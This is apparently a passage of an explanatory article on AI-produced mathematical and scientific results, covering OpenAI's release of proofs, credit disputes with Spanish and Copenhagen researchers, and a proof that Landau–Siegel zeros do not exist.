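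Less is known about how most of the year's other proofs were produced. In October OpenAI released solutions to 372 of the about 4,000 open problems it had posed to its model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found in *On mass-produced math* that only ten of the solutions came with the prompts. Without the prompts, nobody outside the company can tell whether people suggested a method or only stated the problem. This matters when credit is disputed. OpenAI corrected its announcement of a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, to acknowledge Spanish mathematicians. They told RTVE, in *El "juego de ecuaciones" que acercó a matemáticos españoles* (2026), that the method was theirs.

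In all of these cases mathematicians had stated the question in advance, and a proof can be checked objectively. A system can then reach new ideas by trying combinations and keeping those that pass a reliable check. Lean provides this check for proofs, and an automatic score provides it in evolutionary search with language models. Much research has neither a question stated in advance nor a reliable check, so the proofs are weak evidence of how original a model would be there.

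Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

If that is right, the Copenhagen results could not have reached the agents by either route. That would not rule out Mestre's own suspicion, which could be checked only against the instructions given to the agents. It is also quite possible that the agents found the enzymes independently, because the enzymes were already in the microbes and anyone can search the same databases. In that case the finding was new to Claude and to the published record, but the Copenhagen team made it first.

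### Erwin on AI

Nautilus asked Erwin whether AI amounts to genuine novelty or innovation. He said that replacing programmers and changing how people search the web are not truly novel contributions. Some aspects of AI did seem new to him, because they appear to create spaces nobody could anticipate and do things people couldn't do before. He added, "I don't understand enough about it to know whether that's really true."

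Erwin uses "innovation" to mean a novelty that changes its surroundings, and the effect on mathematics is a reasonable place to look for one. OpenAI's October release included a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist. These hypothetical zeros of functions related to the zeta function would have disrupted the expected behaviour of prime numbers. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, reports that mathematicians then competed to find the simplest version of the proof, often with the help of a model. Ben Green of the University of Oxford obtained an elegant version through conversations with OpenAI's Astra and wrote that "no human originality is claimed". Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, shortened the proof to three pages.

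The proof also ruled out one route to other famous conjectures, including the one that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, which would have followed if the zeros had existed. "It's all moot now," said Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal, who had spent decades on the problem.

The counterexample on Hilbert space is too recent for anyone to know whether it will have comparable effects. Within days the mathematician Cătălin Badea published a step-by-step explanation of the coupled blocks, so others can now try the technique on their own operators.
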